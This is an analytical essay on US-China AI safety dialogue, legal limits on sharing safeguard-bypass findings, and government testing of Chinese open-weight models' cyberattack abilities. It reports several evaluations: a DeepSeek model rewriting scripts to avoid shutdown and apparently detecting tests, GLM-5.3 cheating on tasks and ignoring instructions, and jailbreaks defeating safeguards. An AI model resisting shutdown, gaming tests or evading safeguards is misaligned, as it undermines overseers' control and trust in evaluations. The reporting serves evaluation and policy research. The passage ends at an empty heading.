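OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere attended two confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. DailyAI, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, so most of the Chinese participants were not people who build Chinese AI. Google DeepMind was briefed on the meetings but did not take part.

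In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico account relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and possible ways to coordinate an international slowdown. Ng said the American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took AI risks.

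Neither side announced an agreement afterwards. Concordia could tell OpenAI's staff what Chinese developers thought, but it couldn't make promises for them. Concordia also does business with those developers. A month after the visit, it published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had paid for. Concordia set the fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. Working with these developers gives Concordia a better view of the industry than most outsiders have, but also a reason to want the industry to look responsible.

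Contact also runs in the other direction, and Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. In July 2026 Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, spoke at a forum in Shanghai with Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists open weights and self-improving AI among the subjects. At the first meeting of an official Chinese group he chairs, Zhou suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A developer could then satisfy two governments with one test, but each government would need to know how the other's testers worked.

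### What companies tell one another

American developers share more with each other than with anyone in China. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum has no Chinese members. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement does not cover model weights, training methods, prices or release plans.

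The companies also cooperate against Chinese competitors. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (April 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect attempts to distil their models. A Chinese developer that asked to join their safety exchanges would be seeking help from companies that were jointly watching for its accounts.

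Even American companies find some kinds of sharing with each other difficult. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. They nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models again in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Some Chinese companies have made public safety commitments. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was among 16 companies that signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish plans for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Neither set of commitments requires American and Chinese companies to warn each other of dangers.

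Company leaders have since asked governments to fill that gap. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for fast, shared incident reporting at the UN Security Council, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global alert system, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A company may want a government to run the exchange because sharing information directly with a Chinese rival is legally risky.

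### What the law allows

Suppose an engineer at an American developer finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of many models, including Z.ai's, and wants to warn Z.ai privately.

US export rules treat giving controlled technical information to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so Americans need a licence to send the company even technology that most foreign buyers could receive without one. A short warning might not count as technology, but a detailed explanation of why a safeguard fails and how to repair it might. The rules generally don't apply to openly published information. An engineer might therefore need a licence to send Zhipu the details of an attack privately, but not to post them online, where criminals would see them too.

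Companies also can't be sure how far the rules reach. According to Fortune (2026), the June order against Anthropic took two of its models offline worldwide. After that, a cautious lawyer might advise the engineer to say nothing to Z.ai.

Competition law is less of a problem for a simple warning. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, but in 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break it. Exchanging prices or release dates would be much riskier. The coordinated slowdown that American researchers asked Concordia about would also be much riskier if companies arranged it themselves, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they offered. Governments could reduce that risk by authorising the agreement in law.

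The engineer's employer may also regard the finding as a trade secret. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that shares one with a competitor without a confidentiality agreement may lose that protection. An employee who knowingly shares one without permission can go to prison, and can be sentenced to a longer term if the disclosure is meant to benefit a foreign government.

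Some barriers are company policies. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, even if they operate outside China. These rules still allow warnings, but they prevent Z.ai's engineers from openly buying access to Claude to test whether the attack works on it too.

Z.ai's engineers might not be free to reply in full. Under Chinese rules from 2021, they may tell a foreign company about an unpublished flaw in its product, but not other foreign organisations such as CAISI. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", a loosely defined category that could easily include test results at a government laboratory. The engineers would also need to check China's new export controls on AI.

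Political pressure can stop contact that the law permits. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In July 2026 leading Chinese technology companies declined to meet a commission that advises the US Congress, on its first visit to China in seven years. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the refusal "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The companies may have had their own reasons to decline, since the commission studies China as a security problem and the United States was then accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models.

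### Which side discloses more

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, is the newest index to grade developers from both countries. The institute's staff collected public documents on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the evidence in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. In the table, the overall score runs from 0 to 4.3, and risk assessment covers how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check.

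| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | D- |

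Three American developers are well ahead of everyone else, but xAI shares no more than Z.ai or Alibaba. The information-sharing grade also covers more than disclosure, with ten indicators that include whether a company answered the institute's own survey, joined an EU code of practice and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Chinese companies may therefore score badly without hiding anything about their models. All three Chinese companies also failed on risk assessment, which is harder to explain away. The institute found that Z.ai had no published safety framework, two years after its promise in Seoul.

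A newer count by the research firm SemiAnalysis covers only Chinese companies. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of the models had results available by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The percentage is also low partly because the count includes minor models, which a developer can release by the dozen, and years when few developers anywhere published such results. Measuring the gap between Chinese and American companies would require a matching American count.

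Concordia counted companies instead and found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year, according to a September column in Jewish World Review. Both counts can be right, because a company that reports results for one of its fifty models is included in Concordia's five but has a reporting rate of 2 percent in the other count.

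Chinese disclosure has improved since the index. Concordia's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 includes results unfavorable to the company. The model rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of the relevant cases without external guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. Attacks designed to bypass its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia adds that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so the shutdown figures should be treated with some caution. The figures without guardrails matter more for anyone who runs the open weights.

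Ma Jingjing (2026) reports two more disclosures in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. DeepSeek published a policy for managing severe risks, which the index had faulted it for lacking. MiniMax said its new M4 model had broken cryptographic schemes with no publicly known weaknesses and had attacked the company's own systems, which MiniMax strengthened as a result. MiniMax's disclosure is useful to other developers and also advertises M4's capabilities.

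### How much the contact achieves

Supporters of unofficial contact can point to a change in China's policy debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in the gravest AI risks to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures helped make safety a legitimate concern for policymakers by attending the Bletchley summit and signing a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, though policymakers still put economic growth first. China later set up a counterpart to the British and American AI institutes. Foreign contact was probably only part of the cause, since other events, including the release of ChatGPT, happened around the same time.

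There is better evidence that these contacts survive political quarrels. The two governments held no formal AI talks between May 2024 and the second half of 2026, but scientists met in Venice, Singapore and Shanghai in that time. In October 2025 former officials and experts from both countries held the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. They discussed subjects including semiconductors and produced a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Concordia visited OpenAI weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation.

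Supporters also cite the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met during the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influence on several arms treaties, including the 1972 limits on missile defences. American scientists had told their Soviet colleagues for years that missile defences would fuel the arms race. Premier Alexei Kosygin scornfully rejected that argument in 1967, but Soviet leaders later changed their minds. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to sign, since missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm. The comparison is also weaker for AI, because many of the Pugwash scientists advised the governments that owned the weapons, while private companies own most advanced AI models.

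Critics who call the dialogues symbolic have a good case when it comes to companies. Professors sign most of the statements, the biggest Chinese developers missed the Geneva meetings, and Z.ai did not publish the framework it had promised. The statements may still influence officials, but nobody has shown that any of them made a developer change or delay a model.

Whether sharing is one-sided depends on what one counts. American developers publish more test results, and some Chinese testers publish selectively. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, describes a safety test from CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, that covered topics such as power-seeking by models. The institute's early 2025 update reported only how often models made things up. However, Americans can download and closely examine most leading Chinese models, while Chinese researchers can't do this with Claude or GPT-6.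 The Chinese visitors also gave the briefing at OpenAI's office in October.

The best-documented leaks did not involve safety meetings. American companies say Chinese competitors distilled their models by sending them large numbers of questions. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China, after he copied confidential files to a personal account. A meeting about published research gives a spy little to take, but the risk would grow if companies began to exchange unpublished attacks or let each other's engineers test new models. The engineer with a warning for Z.ai could avoid most of this risk by sending only the wording that defeats the safeguards, without explaining how she found it.

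## How governments monitor open-weight models

Chinese developers publish few safety results, but a foreign government can download their open-weight models and test them without the developers' permission. An early American plan for testing such models regularly came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. President Biden had asked whether the government should restrict the publication of weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) advised against restrictions for the time being and proposed monitoring instead.

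### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three courses: restricting open weights, monitoring them while staying ready to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA thought the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It therefore wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some kinds of models later.

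The summary in Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* describes a three-step government plan for monitoring open-weight models. To collect evidence, the government would support research, encourage standards and track indicators of particular risks. It might also require developers to accept audits and disclose information.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would compare each indicator with a threshold set in advance. For cyberattacks, they might decide that they needed a new policy once an open model could break into a fully updated web browser unaided. They would also have to judge the marginal risk, meaning how much the open model added to what attackers could already do with closed models or ordinary software. NTIA admitted that this would be extremely difficult even for someone who could perfectly predict models' performance (quoted in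 Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024).

NTIA advised officials to prepare responses to different scenarios so that they could act quickly when an indicator crossed its threshold. These responses could include restricting a class of models or taking milder measures.

This plan made sense in 2024, when the best-known open models came from American companies such as Meta. The US government could have tried to stop Meta from publishing its next model. It has no such power over Z.ai or Moonshot AI in Beijing, so its main options for responding to a dangerous Chinese model are to warn people, strengthen defences and restrict the model's use at home.

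### What Washington kept

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That requirement was the closest the United States came to the compulsory disclosures NTIA had in mind.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept NTIA's support for open models and some of its evidence gathering. It directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for security flaws and censorship, and to track their adoption. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, has also published a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release and what makes this difficult.

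The thresholds for government action have largely disappeared, at least in public. CAISI's assessments compare Chinese models with American ones but don't specify a score at which the government would act.

The government was also slow at first to publish test results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security, a law and policy site, that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but indecisive leaders at the Commerce Department let the results languish for months. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September, 253 days after R1 came out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has since proposed a 72-hour limit for publishing a national security assessment of each major model.

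### The Chinese models CAISI has tested

The newest of these models is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities so far.

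One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build an attack. It can demonstrate up to 16 abilities per flaw, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 out of 16, or 61 percent, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent when CAISI tested it in July. The comparison is rough, because CAISI took GLM-5.3's best result from three attempts at each task and may not have done the same for Mythos Preview.

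*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous, although CAISI's ExploitBench result supports its view of the model's ability. The safeguard figures matter less than they would for a closed model. An attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to a joint report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026).

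CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The leading models managed to run code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, but Kimi K3 never did.

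The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where a full attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often. The network had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm.

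CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers more subjects. It compares GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with closed models from Anthropic (Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and OpenAI (GPT-5.5). The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
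| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience: difficult science questions | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| OTIS-AIME: school mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 was about as good as the other models at mathematics but well behind on long tasks such as building an attack. A government that looked only at exam-style questions would have underestimated the gap.

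CAISI uses item response theory to combine such results into one score for each model. Examiners use the same method to compare students who took different exams. It estimates how difficult each task is and how capable each model is, which lets CAISI compare new models with old ones that were given different tests. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50 percent chance, a model 400 points ahead has a 91 percent chance. The estimate is less certain when it is based on few tests, and Kimi K3's cyber score came from ExploitBench alone.

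In an earlier assessment in spring 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models across five fields, including cybersecurity, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes CAISI's first evaluation, in 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The American models did better in nearly every category.

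Outsiders can't repeat all of this work. PortBench is secret, which keeps developers from training on it but also prevents Z.ai from checking the result. Small choices in how a test is run can also change a score. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. CAISI used the prompt for the published results and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's own results.

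Critics also have reason to question CAISI's motives. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and restricts chip exports to China. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue against relying on foreign AI. But CAISI has reported results that favour Chinese models. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried could hijack the model when it worked as an agent.

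### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far leading open models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability. AISI gives both kinds of model the same tasks, finds the closed model that performs about as well as the open one, and counts the months between their releases.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It also ran models ten times on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones". On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open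 models from January to September 2025.

Estimates of the capability lag vary with the subject and the test:

| Open model | What was compared | Closed model or group | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
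| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability (CAISI) | Leading American models | About 8 months |

The range of four to seven months comes from two open models and two kinds of test, and is not a statistical margin of error. Closed models appear at irregular intervals, so a lag can change by a month or two depending on which one is the nearest match. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try everything that might have improved their performance. The estimate covers only cyber ability, so a health ministry can't use it to predict when an open model will have dangerous skills in biology.

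AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in ability it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder thought the Kimi K3 results, also published in July, fitted the same pattern of lags. GLM-5.3 was a harder test of that pattern. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai announced its model 129 days later and planned to publish the weights 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. If the two models are about equally good at building attacks, the lag was between four and five months, near the short end of AISI's range.

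However, GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview at everything. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

The House chairmen concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. But at the end of November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, difficulties with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Both could be right if the lag is shorter for cyberattacks than for other abilities, or if it grows again.

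### What defenders can do with the time

Suppose a developer announces on 1 March that its closed model is the first that can break into a common type of hospital server. If open models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months, an open model with the same ability should appear between 1 July and 1 October, which gives defenders 122 to 214 days to prepare.

If the manufacturer of a hospital server starts repairing a flaw on 1 March and takes 60 days, and hospitals take another 90 days to install the repair, they finish on 29 July. The hospitals are safe if an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw arrives in October. If it arrives on 1 July, attackers have four weeks in which the hospitals are still vulnerable. With a nine-month lag, the model would arrive on 1 December and the hospitals would have 275 days.

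The time before open models catch up is useful only if defenders know about the ability and can use the closed model to find their own flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before any open model had caught up, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, the defenders would have learned of those flaws later, and the open models would still have arrived.

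A model's price also matters, because attackers can make more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. A model that succeeded in an average of one in 50 attempts would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 71. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, but an attacker can spread them over many targets.

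### How tools and permissions change the result

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, the software that passes it instructions, lets it run programs and returns the results. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this software. The danger also depends on the permissions a user grants. A model that can only answer questions might explain how to search a hospital's network for weak passwords, but a model given a command line, a stolen login and permission to keep going can carry out the search.

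A test at Japan's AI Safety Institute showed how much a harness can affect a score. On 2 October 2026 the institute published tests of GLM-5.2 and two Claude models, and concluded that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then ran the newer GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench with the same method, and the model averaged 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

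The institute found the reason for the surprising result in the logs. GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it would have received no credit for any attack it had built on those. The institute changed three settings, two of which affected whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, more than Opus 4.8's 5.22, and ran code of its choice on seven tasks. The institute could not tell which of the three changes had raised the score. If it had published the first score without checking the logs, it would have told defenders that the new model was almost harmless.

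Scores can also be too high. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found the model had cheated on some tasks and repeatedly ignored instructions. A model that finds an answer in a file the testers forgot to hide has not shown that it can solve the problem. But an attacker would hardly mind a model ignoring rules, so testers need to record how a model succeeded as well as whether it did.

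Test results from the day of release are provisional, because anyone can later build a better harness for an open model, and attackers won't necessarily publish theirs. The Japanese institute also notes that a low score under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Monitoring therefore has to include retesting old models with new tools.

### What a government can observe

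A government can measure an open model's ability on its own machines, but it has to infer most of what happens after release.

Downloads are the easiest sign of adoption to count. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point, and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss. CAISI took this as a sign that few people had adopted it. The count leaves out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and doesn't show how people used the model.

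Modified copies are harder to follow. People who publish a modified model on Hugging Face often name the original, which lets researchers count the models derived from it. A company that puts a modified model inside a product may never say which model it started with. The House chairmen describe models that companies adapt, rename and build into other products. To find out how American companies used Chinese models, the chairmen's committees had to request documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

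Companies that host open models for others can see how much traffic each model receives and, if their terms allow it, what customers ask. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot should therefore at least know who its largest hosts are. The requirement does not cover a company that runs the model only for its own staff.

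Incidents can reveal uses of a model that nobody anticipated. According to public reports cited by the House chairmen, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Such incidents show how attackers use a model in practice, but only after the attackers have done damage and investigators have recovered enough evidence to identify the model.

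When people run open-weight models on their own machines, their use is almost invisible to outsiders. When criminals and spies used Claude in their attacks, Anthropic could study their methods and publish what it found because the requests had passed through its service. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about criminals running teams of hacking agents on private copies of open models, where no company can watch them.

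Size limits private use somewhat. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes at least ten of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Few criminals own that much equipment, though many could rent it. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who ran open models on hijacked cloud computers. In that case, the owner might first notice the misuse through a higher bill. Smaller models run on a laptop, so they don't leave this trace.

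### Whether monitoring comes too late

Monitoring can't undo a release, and AISI describes the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous open model as "persistent and irreversible". Critics conclude that governments should focus on the period before release.

Testers can do some of their work before a model's weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service 11 days before it was due to publish the weights, which gave AISI and CAISI time to report that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Both ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Z.ai's two-week delay gave other testers a similar opportunity. But neither company had to wait for a government's verdict, and a developer that publishes its weights on the first day leaves no time for this testing. Legally requiring tests before release is a separate proposal.

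Test results are still useful to defenders after a model is released. The Japanese institute suggests that companies use them to decide which software flaws to fix first. If a test shows that an open model can exploit a flaw, a company would check the logs to see exactly what the model did. It would then check whether its own systems run the affected version of the software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the fix is installed. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better decisions than existing methods.

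Speed matters for all of these uses. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but it cites Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so the public can't have seen that version until at least a month after release. An attacker could have used the model throughout that time. The case for monitoring is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because defences against biological attacks could take years and a few months' warning would achieve much less.

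### Whether monitoring models means monitoring people

A government that can't see how people use open models privately could require cloud companies to identify customers who run powerful ones, or to search those customers' requests for signs of an attack. In January 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

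This would remove one of the main reasons for using open models. NTIA, quoted by MeriTalk, listed among their benefits that people can use them without sharing data with anyone else. A hospital might run an open model on its own computers because the law forbids sending patient records elsewhere, and a journalist might do so to protect a source.

Most of the monitoring that governments have made public doesn't need information about individuals. CAISI can test a model without knowing who uses it, and Hugging Face can report total downloads without naming anyone. After a crime, police can ask a court for a particular customer's records, as they already do with telephone companies. The privacy objection is stronger against constant searches of everyone's requests, which would intrude on many innocent people and still miss an attacker who ran the model on their own computer. Governments could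 reassure users by publishing what they collect from hosting companies and banning its use for other purposes.

### Tests that a rival might believe

China has reasons to distrust an American test of a Chinese model. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, ran a translation of the report that proposed the 72-hour limit. In an introduction, its editors wrote that the report's "security threats" ultimately served to lobby for holding China down, and they urged readers to read it critically. Americans might react similarly to news that a Chinese institute had found Claude unsafe.

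Anyone who doubts a developer's claims about an open-weight model can at least test the model themselves. Three organisations with different interests have published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported about 8.70 out of 16, Japan's institute 8.34 and CAISI about 9.8. Their methods differed. Z.ai used Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic, according to its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*. CAISI took the best of three attempts, while the Japanese institute generally made only one. The scores were still fairly close, which is good evidence that the model's ability is real and that none of the organisations invented a score.

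The United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods through an international network, according to Just Security. China is not a member. Beijing might prefer an institute in Singapore to one in Japan, because Japan is an American ally. Zhou Bowen's proposal that countries recognise each other's results would be easier to try with open-weight models, since both sides could download the same model, agree on a test harness and publish their logs.

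A public test such as ExploitBench is well suited to monitoring open-weight models, but developers can train on it. It also covers only known flaws in one piece of software, without the other protections of a real browser.

Such exchanges would also be unequal as long as the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest American models are closed. Hedlin argues that the two countries could agree on common safety standards more easily if both published leading open models, because their commitments would then be comparable. Until the United States does so, it could offer Chinese institutes OpenAI's gpt-oss to test, though they can already download it.

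## The proposal to test every capable model before release

By the time government testers find that an open-weight model is dangerous, copies are usually already circulating. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, so that developers would learn of dangers earlier. He accepted that the tests would have to cover China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

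### Why Amodei wants tests and not a ban

American officials were then reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that he worries about two dangers. An authoritarian government could build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Separately, criminals or terrorists could use a capable model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the model itself could behave dangerously. His case for testing goes roughly like this:

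1. A ban does nothing about the first danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.
2. Keeping Chinese models out of American businesses does nothing about the second, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.
3. Open weights may still make the second danger worse, since a developer can't monitor or withdraw them.
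4. How much worse depends on the model, and testers can find out before release by checking its cyber and biological abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intended.
5. Attackers can choose a model from any country, so "even the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, would have to take part.
6. China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because they threaten it too.

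The first two steps are a good argument against a ban on business use. The fourth is harder to apply than it sounds. A closed model with a dangerous ability can pass a safety test because its developer's filters and monitoring stop most people from using that ability. The same weights could fail if the developer published them, because users can run them without those protections. So a rule that applied the same test to all models could block the most capable open-weight models while approving closed models with the same abilities. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights as a category, but a strict test could come close to banning the strongest open-weight models unless developers can build safeguards that still work after the weights are published.

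### What the industry letter disputes

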